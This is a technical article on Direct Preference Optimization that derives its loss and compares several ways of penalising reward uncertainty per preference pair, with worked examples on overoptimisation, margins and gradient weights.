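# Uncertainty penalties for individual preference pairs in Direct Preference Optimization

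## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and overoptimisation

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to human judgements, and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO drops the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons directly. Its loss treats all comparisons as equally reliable, even if one is an annotator's misclick and another is a unanimous verdict. Uncertainty penalties modify the loss by shifting, weighting or rescaling each comparison's contribution according to how uncertain the underlying reward is.

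### From comparisons to a loss

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). Typically a model answers the prompt twice and an annotator picks the better answer. The dataset usually records only this choice, not how much better the winner was or how sure the annotator felt.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such picks to rewards. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

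$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the derivation below depends on this.

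The other ingredient is the goal of training. A policy is the language model regarded as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. RLHF looks for a policy that earns high reward without straying far from a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before any preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

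The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy. RLHF optimises this objective by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the model. Rafailov and colleagues derived a loss for the same objective algebraically, in four steps.

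**1. Solve for the optimal policy.** For a single prompt, expanding the KL term turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r) + \beta\log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is greatest when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimum. It is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible in practice.

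**2. Invert the formula for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

**3. Subtracting one reward from the other** cancels $\beta \log Z(x)$, because this term depends only on the prompt, which both responses in a pair share. The intractable sum $Z(x)$ therefore doesn't have to be computed.

**4. Substitute the difference into Bradley-Terry.** The probability of the observed preference now contains only policies. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the optimal one and maximising the likelihood of the data gives the DPO loss for one pair:

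$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\rho), \qquad \rho = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The implicit reward of a response, $\hat r(y)$, is β times the log of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for that response. The implicit margin, ρ, is the difference between the two implicit rewards. Training averages this loss over all pairs, weighting them equally.

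### Which pairs push hardest

The gradient of the loss is the direction and size of the correction that each pair contributes:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\rho)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so the bracket raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\rho)$ scales the size of this update. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so ρ is zero and the factor is one half for every pair. Later, ρ differs between pairs, and the factor is largest for the pairs that the policy ranks worst compared with the reference. A pair with ρ = 3 has a factor of about 0.05 and a pair with ρ = −3 has a factor of about 0.95, so the second contributes about twenty times as much to the update, other things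 equal.

When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the language model could degenerate. But a pair can have a very negative margin either because the policy has something to learn from it or because the label is wrong. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) examine the second case in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*. If an annotator marks the worse response as chosen, a policy that has learned sensible preferences from the rest of the data will tend to give the pair a low ρ. The factor $\sigma(-\rho)$ then gives nearly full weight to an update in the wrong direction. They argue that an overfitted policy can also give a low ρ to pairs whose responses are about equally good. In the plain loss, the only protection is the quality of the reference policy.

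β stands in front of the whole expression as well as inside ρ, which complicates its reputation as the knob that controls distance from the reference. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at several values of β with a fixed learning rate. On the usual reading, a smaller β should let the policy move further. The KL divergence instead peaked in the middle, at 0.83 per token for β = 0.002 against 0.54 for β = 0.01, and at the smallest value the policy hardly left the reference, because a tiny β also makes for tiny gradients. Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent. The adaptive optimisers common in practice hide part of the effect, though it returns when β is very small.

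### One fixed label and no finite minimum

Suppose a hundred annotators judge the same pair and 75 prefer $y_w$. The average loss over their labels is $-0.75\log\sigma(\rho) - 0.25\log\sigma(-\rho)$, which has its minimum at ρ = log(0.75/0.25), about 1.1, so the dissenting labels keep the margin finite. Preference datasets, however, usually contain one label per pair. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(\rho)$ alone, which falls towards zero as ρ grows. Its slope is never zero, so every further training step on the pair pushes the margin wider, even if only slightly. The loss treats the single label as certain, and under Bradley-Terry a certain preference implies an infinite difference in reward.

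Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, made this precise for a simplified case in which no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own free parameter. For any positive β, every global minimiser of the DPO loss sends the ratio of chosen to rejected probability, measured against the reference, to infinity. β changes only how fast training approaches that limit. A more worrying corollary is that the policy can minimise the loss while giving nearly all its probability to text that appears nowhere in the data. It need only drive the probability of the rejected responses to zero and leave the chosen ones with some positive probability, however small. The assumptions are stylised, but Fisch and colleagues point out that a model with billions of parameters and one annotation per pair is not so far from meeting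 them.

According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues had already observed that dropping the reward model also removes a source of regularisation, which leaves DPO prone to converge on deterministic choices. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), replaces $-\log\sigma(\rho)$ with a squared loss around a fixed target for the margin, so each pair's loss is minimised at a finite margin.

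### Overoptimisation

Real training runs are finite, so the practical concern is what happens to the responses along the way. Overoptimisation occurs when further training improves the proxy (the loss, or a learned reward) while true quality stalls or falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for methods with an explicit reward model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and tracked the gold score while optimising against the proxy.

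DPO trains no separate proxy, so it was not obvious that it would also overoptimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They compared DPO with IPO and with SLiC, a related method that uses a hinge loss, at seven values of β and on three sizes of the open Pythia models (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). Each run made one pass through 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summaries for 256 held-out prompts beat the ones in the dataset.

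For all three losses, win rates rose with distance from the reference policy and then fell. Under weak KL constraints, most runs peaked after the first quarter of the data and then got worse. The model had not yet seen most of the pairs even once, so overfitting through repetition cannot explain the decline. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of decline almost at once, while the 6.9-billion model was more resistant. IPO was more resistant than DPO or SLiC, as one would expect of a loss with a finite target. A formula from the earlier RLHF work, $R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$ with $d$ the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ fitted constants, described the win rates well, though a plain quadratic in $d$ did about equally well. The most useful result for a practitioner may be that neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was closely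 related to the win rate, so someone watching those two numbers would have missed the decline.

Their explanation, like that of Fisch and colleagues, is that the preference pairs constrain the policy too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, and one annotator prefers the first to the second while another prefers the second to the first. The loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives the first two equal probability. It can give each a probability of one half, or it can give each almost none and put nearly all the probability on the third response, which no annotator saw. In a toy decision tree with a single preference pair, the trained policies moved substantial probability to paths outside the data.

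The models in this study are small and old by current standards, a language model judged the outputs, and nearly all the results come from one summarisation task. A check on Gemma2-2b with dialogue data showed similar trends for DPO and SLiC. Many later papers, including the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cite the finding without repeating the experiments, so the number of citations overstates the evidence.

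Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, describe the same drift and decline, and cite experiments by Tang and colleagues in which methods that learn from a fixed dataset deteriorated more than methods that sample fresh responses during training. To explain this, they approximate the DPO loss near ρ = 0 as $\log 2 - \rho/2 + \rho^2/8$, where the linear term widens the margin and the squared term restrains it. The squared term acts like a KL penalty only if the responses come from the current policy. In a fixed dataset they come from an earlier policy, so the restraint weakens as the current policy moves away from it. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, with a constructed example in which DPO avoids overfitting only at large β. *Weights-Rotated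 Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the failure produces overlong answers with meaningless repetition.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and pessimism

The failures above involve two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the reward that more data could remove. If a dataset contains only three pairs about Portuguese tax law, a reward estimate for a new answer on that subject is little better than a guess, and three thousand more pairs would improve it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer a terse summary and 40 prefer a detailed one, asking 10,000 people would measure the split more precisely but would not remove it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists noise and differences among annotators as recognised problems of preference data.

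The two call for different remedies. A known 60–40 split is a reason to want a modest margin (about 0.4, by the same calculation as before) instead of an infinite one, but not a reason to distrust the estimate. Ignorance about tax law does make the estimate less trustworthy. A single label in a dataset does not show which of the two is present.

When a learner has a fixed dataset and cannot test its guesses, the standard response to epistemic uncertainty is pessimism, which means acting on a cautious estimate of the reward. This is typically the estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty, which statisticians call a lower confidence bound. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-action example, illustrated here with added numbers. Response A has an estimated reward of 1.1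 with an uncertainty of 1.0, and response B has an estimate of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1. The reference policy gives them equal probability, and β is 0.1. By the formula for the optimal policy, a learner that trusts the estimates makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B, although A's lead of 0.1 could easily be an accident of the data. A pessimistic learner that subtracts each response's uncertainty from its estimate compares 0.1 for A with 0.9 for B, and chooses B almost every time.

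A pessimist will pass over A even though it may really be the better response. The argument for pessimism is that a policy that seeks out high estimates will find the ones that are too high, while underestimates do little damage beyond a missed opportunity. Fisch and colleagues cite a large body of theory and experiment in reinforcement learning from fixed datasets as evidence that, without pessimism, algorithms learn bad behaviour that the data failed to rule out.

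RLHF has an explicit reward from which the penalty can be subtracted, whereas DPO has only pairs and their margins. Houliston and colleagues include the penalty in the KL-regularised objective and repeat the four steps above, which adds a shift inside σ. Other methods multiply a pair's loss by a weight or divide its margin by a scale. How do these per-pair changes affect the trained policy, and can they prevent overoptimisation when part of the problem comes from responses that appear in no pair?

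## Shifting the margin by a penalised reward

To make DPO pessimistic, Houliston and colleagues assume that a separate reward model gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ and an uncertainty $u(y \mid x)$, which they define as the standard deviation of the score. During training, $u$ is fixed, so it appears in the loss but has no gradient of its own.

Suppose that 80 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, so the preference probability is 0.8. The reward model's uncertainty is higher for A's reward (u = 0.9) than for B's (u = 0.3). If DPO trains on all 100 labels, the implicit margin of A over B converges to log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

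### Subtracting the uncertainty

The penalised objective has r − u where the original has r:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - u(y \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Because u is fixed, this is the old optimisation problem with a different reward, and the solution has the same form:

$$\pi_u(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_u(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,(r(x,y) - u(y \mid x))/\beta}$$

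At β = 0.6, the value in Houliston and colleagues' own training runs, an uncertainty of 0.9 multiplies a response's probability by $e^{-1.5}$, about 0.22, before normalisation. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_u(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z_u(x) + u(y \mid x)$$

The next step fixes the sign of the penalty. Annotators compare the answers and know nothing of the reward model's doubts, so Bradley-Terry still applies to r and not to r − u. (If it applied to r − u, the uncertainties would drop out and plain DPO would come back.) In the difference between the two rewards, $\beta\log Z_u(x)$ cancels as before, but the uncertainties remain:

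$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \rho + u_w - u_l$$

Replacing the optimal policy with the one in training, and maximising the likelihood of the labels, gives the additive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} = -\log\sigma(\rho + u_w - u_l)$$

Adding $u_w - u_l$ to the margin holds A back because the shift counts towards the total needed to fit the labels, so the policy has to supply less of it. The trained margin is the true reward gap minus $(u_w - u_l)$, which for A and B is 1.39 − 0.6 = 0.79. At β = 0.6, plain DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by about ten, and the additive loss multiplies them by 3.7.

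If the difference in uncertainty is large enough, the policy moves against the annotators' preference. If A's uncertainty were 2.0, the shift would be 1.7 and the margin would settle at −0.31, so training would make B more likely relative to A even though four in five annotators chose A. The lower confidence bound is meant to allow this result, so objecting to the result means objecting to pessimism itself.

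The algebra works for any quantity subtracted from each response's reward. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applies it to answer length, subtracting α for each unit of length to get a shift of $\alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|$. With α = 0.01, a chosen answer 60 tokens longer than the rejected one gets the same shift as A.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, shift the margin the other way. Their loss is $-\log\sigma(\rho - \Delta)$, where the offset Δ grows with how much better the chosen response scores than the rejected one, so stronger preferences require wider margins. They also prove that if Gumbel noise, the noise that makes Bradley-Terry exact, is added to each reward, $\sigma(\rho - \Delta)$ is the probability that the chosen response's noisy reward beats the rejected one's by more than Δ. In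 the additive loss, the uncertainty shift for A corresponds to Δ = −0.6, so A counts as the winner as long as its noisy reward does not trail B's by more than 0.6.

The derivation does not require u to be one standard deviation. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the penalty from an adversary who replaces the believed distribution of a reward with a worse one. The adversary minimises the expected reward plus β times the KL divergence between the two distributions. If the believed distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, the minimum is $\mu - s^2/(2\beta)$, so the penalty is the variance divided by 2β. For A and B the shift becomes (0.81 − 0.09)/(2β). This is 0.60 again at β = 0.6, but 3.6 at β = 0.1, which would reduce the margin to −2.21.

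Hahami and colleagues warn that at small β the penalised reward, $\mu - s^2/2\beta$, can fall below the lowest score that any member of an ensemble gave, and that the adversary's coefficient need not equal the one on the KL term. When they average over the uncertainty with no adversary, they derive a bonus of the same size instead of a penalty, $\mu + s^2/2\beta$. The minus sign therefore reflects a concern that the optimiser will exploit errors in the reward, and does not follow from probability theory alone. Houliston and colleagues set the size of the penalty directly, by rescaling u to a chosen percentage of the average implicit reward.

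### What the shift does during training

The shift enters the gradient only through the scalar factor in front:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\rho - (u_w - u_l)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

At the start of training, the additive loss has a factor of σ(−0.6), or 0.35, for the eighty labels that favour A, compared with 0.50 in plain DPO. For the twenty that favour B, A is the rejected response, so the shift becomes −0.6 and the factor is 0.65. Averaged over the labels, the initial push towards A is about half as strong as in plain DPO. The factor multiplies the whole bracket, so uncertainty about A also weakens the downward push on B, even though the reward model's uncertainty about B is low.

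Houliston and colleagues regard both effects as pessimistic. An uncertain chosen response should not gain much, and an uncertain rejected response should lose more. This is consistent as a policy of avoiding uncertain responses, but it fits less well with the original motivation for the penalty, that plain DPO makes strong updates on mislabelled and ambiguous pairs. If an annotator misclicks and marks B as the winner, the *rejected* response is the uncertain one, and the additive loss takes a larger step in the wrong direction than plain DPO would (0.65 against 0.50). They describe the penalty in their abstract as attenuating the gradient for uncertain samples, but the additive version does that only when the chosen response is the more uncertain of the two.

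The settled margin of 0.79 also relies on having a hundred labels. With the usual single label, the loss for A is −log σ(ρ + 0.6), which, like the plain loss, has no minimum at any finite margin. A shifted pair behaves like a plain pair whose margin is already 0.6 wider. Plain DPO's factor falls to 0.05 at a margin of 2.94, and the shifted loss's factor does so at 2.34. If training stops after one pass through the data, the shift will therefore leave A with a smaller margin than plain DPO would, but the margin is limited by the stopping rather than by the loss.

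### Equal uncertainties cancel

The shift is zero when the reward model's uncertainty is the same for A and B, whether both values are 0.9 or 9. A pair with very high but equal uncertainties therefore trains the policy as strongly as a pair with no uncertainty.

If all responses to a prompt have the same uncertainty, subtracting it lowers their rewards equally. This doesn't change the preference probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the optimal policy either.

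Houliston and colleagues treat the cancellation as a defect and designed their preferred method to avoid it. It is not a defect when u is used to choose between A and B, because equal penalties mean that neither reward is more uncertain than the other. It is a defect when u is used to decide how far to trust the label, because the gap between the rewards is still uncertain. If both rewards have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.9, the error in the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.27, nearly as large as the gap of 1.39.

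The pairwise loss also leaves out part of the penalised objective. If there is a third answer, C, whose reward the model estimates with little uncertainty, the optimal policy for r − u moves probability from both A and B towards C. The loss cannot specify this shift because it contains only the difference between A and B. It also contains no u for responses that appear in no pair, although the reward model is probably most uncertain about those.

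One way to avoid the cancellation is to compare each response with an anchor score instead of with the other response. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, learn a separate anchor for each prompt and interpret it as an uncertainty penalty. They train the model so that the chosen response scores above the anchor and the rejected response scores below it. Because the anchor depends only on the prompt, it would cancel within a single margin, but it remains when the two comparisons are separate terms.

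### Shifts that follow the label

Houliston and colleagues' own first remedy is to add the uncertainties instead of subtracting one from the other. Their "absolute" variant has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{abs}} = -\log\sigma(\rho + u_w + u_l)$$

When the uncertainties are nonnegative, the shift is too, so uncertainty about either response weakens the update. For A and B, the shift is 1.2, which lowers the initial factor to 0.23 whichever response the annotator picked.

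They justify the sum by equating the uncertainty of the reward difference with the sum of the two uncertainties. For standard deviations, the sum is an upper bound, exact only if the two errors always move in opposite directions. If the two standard deviations are 0.9 and 0.3, their sum is 1.2, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.95 if the errors are independent. It is 0.6 if they rise and fall together, as they might when one reward model scores everything about a topic inaccurately.

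A more basic problem is that no reward function produces this shift. A penalty attached to each response shifts the margin by $u_A - u_B$ when the annotator picks A and by $u_B - u_A$ when the annotator picks B. The absolute shift is +1.2 in both cases because it always favours the chosen response. At ρ = 0, the loss in effect assigns a probability of 0.77 to "A beats B" and also 0.77 to "B beats A", for a total of 1.54. The derivation that connects DPO to a KL-regularised reward therefore does not apply, and the absolute variant is a heuristic.

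Its settled margin has to come from minimising the average over both kinds of label:

$$-0.8\,\log\sigma(\rho + 1.2) - 0.2\,\log\sigma(-\rho + 1.2)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives a quadratic equation in $e^\rho$ whose positive root is about 2.50, so ρ is about 0.92. That is above the 0.79 of the additive version, even though the shift is twice as large. Larger uncertainties don't lower the margin much further. When the shift s is large, $-\log\sigma(\rho + s)$ is approximately $e^{-s}e^{-\rho}$, so s only rescales the whole loss and no longer affects where the minimum is. The margin approaches 0.69, half of the plain value, and never goes below it. The absolute variant therefore mostly slows learning on an uncertain pair, much as a small pair weight would.

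Another variant sets the shift equal to the probability that the rejected response has the higher true reward. Houliston and colleagues assume independent Gaussian rewards, which makes this probability $\Phi\big((\bar r_l - \bar r_w)/\sqrt{u_w^2 + u_l^2}\big)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\bar r$ the estimated rewards. Here they combine the uncertainties by the square-root rule instead of adding them. If the reward model scores A 1.39 above B, the shift is 0.07 for a label that favours A and 0.93 for one that favours B, so nearly all the damping falls on labels that contradict the reward model. Of the three shifts, this one comes closest to catching misclicks, provided the reward model is right and the annotator is wrong.

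*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) places the uncertainty directly on the reward gap, because preferences carry information only about relative rewards. It uses held-out labels to construct a set of plausible gaps for a pair, then chooses the policy that fits best under the least favourable gap in the set. If the lowest plausible probability of preferring A is 0.6, the best margin in the worst case is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If the plausible values include an even split, the best margin is zero. The target stays finite without requiring a hundred annotators for the pair. Neither the additive nor the absolute shift achieves this.

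Houliston and colleagues also apply the additive penalty to Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which uses a squared loss. Minimising $(\rho + u_w - u_l - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ moves the target margin from 0.5 to $0.5 - (u_w - u_l)$. (Their printed loss has a stray minus sign before the square.) The shift matters more here than in DPO because the IPO loss has a finite minimum for a single label. For A chosen once, the target becomes −0.1, and the policy learns to lean slightly towards the rejected answer. IPO is therefore more sensitive to the raw size of u, since its original target is only 0.5.

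### Multiplying the reward instead

The version that Houliston and colleagues recommend, and that scored highest in their experiment, shrinks each reward by a factor that depends on its uncertainty. They call it energy factor penalisation. The reward in the objective becomes

$$r(x,y)\,e^{-u(y \mid x)/\tau}$$

where τ, called the temperature, sets how fast the reward shrinks. With τ = 2, A's reward is multiplied by 0.64 and B's by 0.86. The optimal policy has the familiar form with this product in the exponent. (One line of their appendix prints r − u there, but the lines after it follow from the product.) Solving for the reward gives

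$$r(x,y) = e^{u(y \mid x)/\tau}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_u(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z_u(x)\right)$$

The factor in front now multiplies the normalising term too, and differs between the two responses. Subtracting one reward from the other leaves a remainder of $\big(e^{u_w/\tau} - e^{u_l/\tau}\big)\,\beta\log Z_u(x)$, which for A and B is about 0.41 times $\beta\log Z_u(x)$. Houliston and colleagues drop it on the ground that Z is close to 1 in practice. What remains is

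$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mult}} = -\log\sigma(\tilde\rho), \qquad \tilde\rho = e^{u_w/\tau}\,\hat r(y_w) - e^{u_l/\tau}\,\hat r(y_l)$$

Equal uncertainties no longer cancel, and each response has its own factor in the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{mult}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\tilde\rho)\,\big[e^{u_w/\tau}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - e^{u_l/\tau}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

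But both of these factors are greater than one. When training starts, $\sigma(-\tilde\rho)$ is 0.50, as in plain DPO. Multiplying by $e^{0.45}$ and $e^{0.15}$ gives 0.78 for the chosen response and 0.58 for the rejected one. The first step on this pair is therefore larger than plain DPO's, and the more uncertain response gets the larger increase. Houliston and colleagues write that the scheme inherits the features of the additive one, but that is not true of these early updates.

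The damping comes later in training, as $\tilde\rho$ grows faster than ρ and the common factor $\sigma(-\tilde\rho)$ falls sooner than in plain DPO. When the implicit rewards are 1 for A and −1 for B, the effective factors are 0.10 and 0.07, against 0.12 for plain DPO. At 0.5 and −0.5, the chosen response still gets a larger factor than under plain DPO, 0.32 against 0.27. A short training run could therefore end before the penalty has any damping effect.

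| Loss | Settled margin of A over B | Initial factor on A (chosen) | Initial factor on B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Additive shift | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Absolute shift | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Multiplicative, τ = 2 | no single value | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Negative rewards cause a different problem, because multiplying by a number below one moves a reward towards zero, which lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one. A response with a reward of −2 ends up at −1.72 if its uncertainty is 0.3 and at −0.27 if its uncertainty is 4, so greater uncertainty raises the penalised reward of a bad response. Subtracting the uncertainty would instead give −2.3 and −6. Negative rewards are not unusual here, since the rejected responses in Houliston and colleagues' test sample average −0.15 on their reward model's scale.

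It would be natural to reply that one can add a constant and make all rewards positive. Under Bradley-Terry the labels permit this, since any constant fits them equally well. The multiplicative penalty, however, gives a different policy for each constant:

- If A has a reward of 1.39 and B has 0, the penalised margin is 0.88.
- Adding 5 to both rewards makes it −0.23, and the policy favours B.
- Subtracting 5 from both makes it 2.00, which is *wider* than the plain margin that the penalty was meant to reduce.

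Annotators split 80 to 20 in all three cases, so you could not tell which case is the real one from any number of extra comparisons between A and B.

Assuming that Z is close to 1 amounts to choosing a constant to add to each prompt's rewards. Houliston and colleagues support the assumption by citing Rafailov and colleagues, but the cited theorem establishes only that, among all the reward functions that fit the same preferences, DPO's implicit reward is the one whose Z equals exactly 1. Picking that reward function is a convention, and it is harmless in plain DPO because all of these functions lead to the same policy. With the multiplicative penalty, exactly one constant per prompt also makes $Z_u$ equal to 1, since $Z_u$ increases with the constant, but different constants now lead to different policies. If the rewards have some other meaningful zero, the dropped remainder can be large.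 $\beta\log Z_u(x)$ is at least the average penalised reward under the reference policy, so for a prompt whose responses have penalised rewards of around 3, the remainder is about 1.2, nearly the size of the reward gap.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) is more explicit about the same difficulty, noting that Bradley-Terry rewards are not automatically utilities. The developer must choose the zero point of its transformation, and the paper suggests the 85th percentile of the base model's responses as a default. Houliston and colleagues' loss also involves a choice of zero point, but they do not present it as a choice.

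A more charitable reading of the choice is that it keeps the policy close to the reference where the reward is uncertain. With $Z_u = 1$, a response with positive penalised reward becomes more likely than under the reference policy and one with negative penalised reward becomes less likely, so shrinking a reward towards zero moves the response back towards its reference probability. This is a sensible rule, and it would explain why the penalty raises the reward of an uncertain bad response. It differs from a lower confidence bound, though, and the loss doesn't guarantee that a given pair will follow it. On the hundred labels, the loss requires only that $1.57\,\hat r(A) - 1.16\,\hat r(B) = 1.39$. Houliston and colleagues note that DPO sometimes lowers the probabilities of both responses. If A's implicit reward falls to −1, the equation puts B's at −2.54, and the margin is 1.54, again wider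 than plain DPO's.

Most of these problems disappear if A and B share the same uncertainty. The two factors are then equal, $Z_u(x)$ cancels exactly, and no constant can change the margin. With u = 0.9 for both, the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.57\,\rho)$ and the margin settles at 0.88 wherever the zero point lies. The initial factor is still 0.78, so the first steps remain larger than plain DPO's, but the penalty now rescales the margin by a single number.

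## Weighting a pair or rescaling its margin

When A and B have equal uncertainties, the multiplicative penalty multiplies the implicit margin by a single number, 1.57 in the last example. A developer can also pick this number directly, without deriving it from a penalised reward. It is just as simple to multiply the whole loss by a weight, or to soften the label so that it gives the rejected response some probability of being the better one. Recent methods use all three changes to account for uncertainty, sometimes together, although they affect the trained policy quite differently.

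### A weight, a scale and a softened label

For one pair, the three losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weight}} = -w\log\sigma(\rho), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scale}} = -\log\sigma(\rho/q), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\rho) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\rho)$$

The pair weight $w$ and the prompt scale $q$ are positive numbers. The smoothing rate ε, between 0 and 0.5, is the share of the label that goes to the rejected response. For A and B, $w$ is 1/(1 + 0.6) = 0.625, where 0.6 is the average of their two uncertainties. We set $q$ to 1.5 and ε to 0.1, and assume for now that the policy can give this pair any margin without affecting other pairs.

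Over the hundred labels, the weighted loss is 0.625 times the plain loss at every margin, so its minimum is still at 1.39 and the policy only takes longer to reach it. This holds only if labels for A and B have the same weight. If the twenty dissenting labels had a weight of 0.4 and the other eighty a weight of 1, the margin would settle at log(0.8/0.08), about 2.30, and the policy would be more certain than the annotators were.

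Dividing by $q$ moves the minimum. With $q$ = 1.5, the average slope is zero when σ(ρ/1.5) = 0.8, which gives a margin of 1.5 × 1.39, or 2.08. At β = 0.6 the policy then multiplies the reference odds of A against B by 32, compared with ten under plain DPO. A larger $q$ therefore takes the policy *further* from the reference, which is odd if $q$ stands for doubt but makes sense if $q$ measures how much randomness enters the annotators' choices on this prompt, so that the probability of preferring A is $\sigma\big((r_A - r_B)/q\big)$. Noise pulls the votes towards an even split, so an 80–20 split on a noisy prompt is evidence of a larger gap in reward. A $q$ above 1 corrects for this aleatoric uncertainty. Pessimism about epistemic uncertainty instead keeps the policy closer to the reference. With u = 0.9 for both responses, Houliston and colleagues' multiplicative penalty is equivalent to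 a $q$ of 0.64.

Label smoothing changes the gradient factor from σ(−ρ) to σ(−ρ) − ε. The new factor is zero at a finite margin and negative above it, so training reduces a margin that has grown too large. This works even if the pair has one fixed label, in which case the target margin for ε = 0.1 is log(0.9/0.1), about 2.20. With the hundred labels, smoothing turns the 80–20 split into 74–26, and the margin settles at 1.05.

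| Loss | Initial factor, label for A | Initial push towards A, average of 100 labels | Final margin, 100 labels | Final margin, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.39 | no finite value |
| Additive shift, 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.79 | no finite value |
| Weight, w = 0.625 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.39 | no finite value |
| Scale, q = 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 2.08 | no finite value |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.05 | 2.20 |

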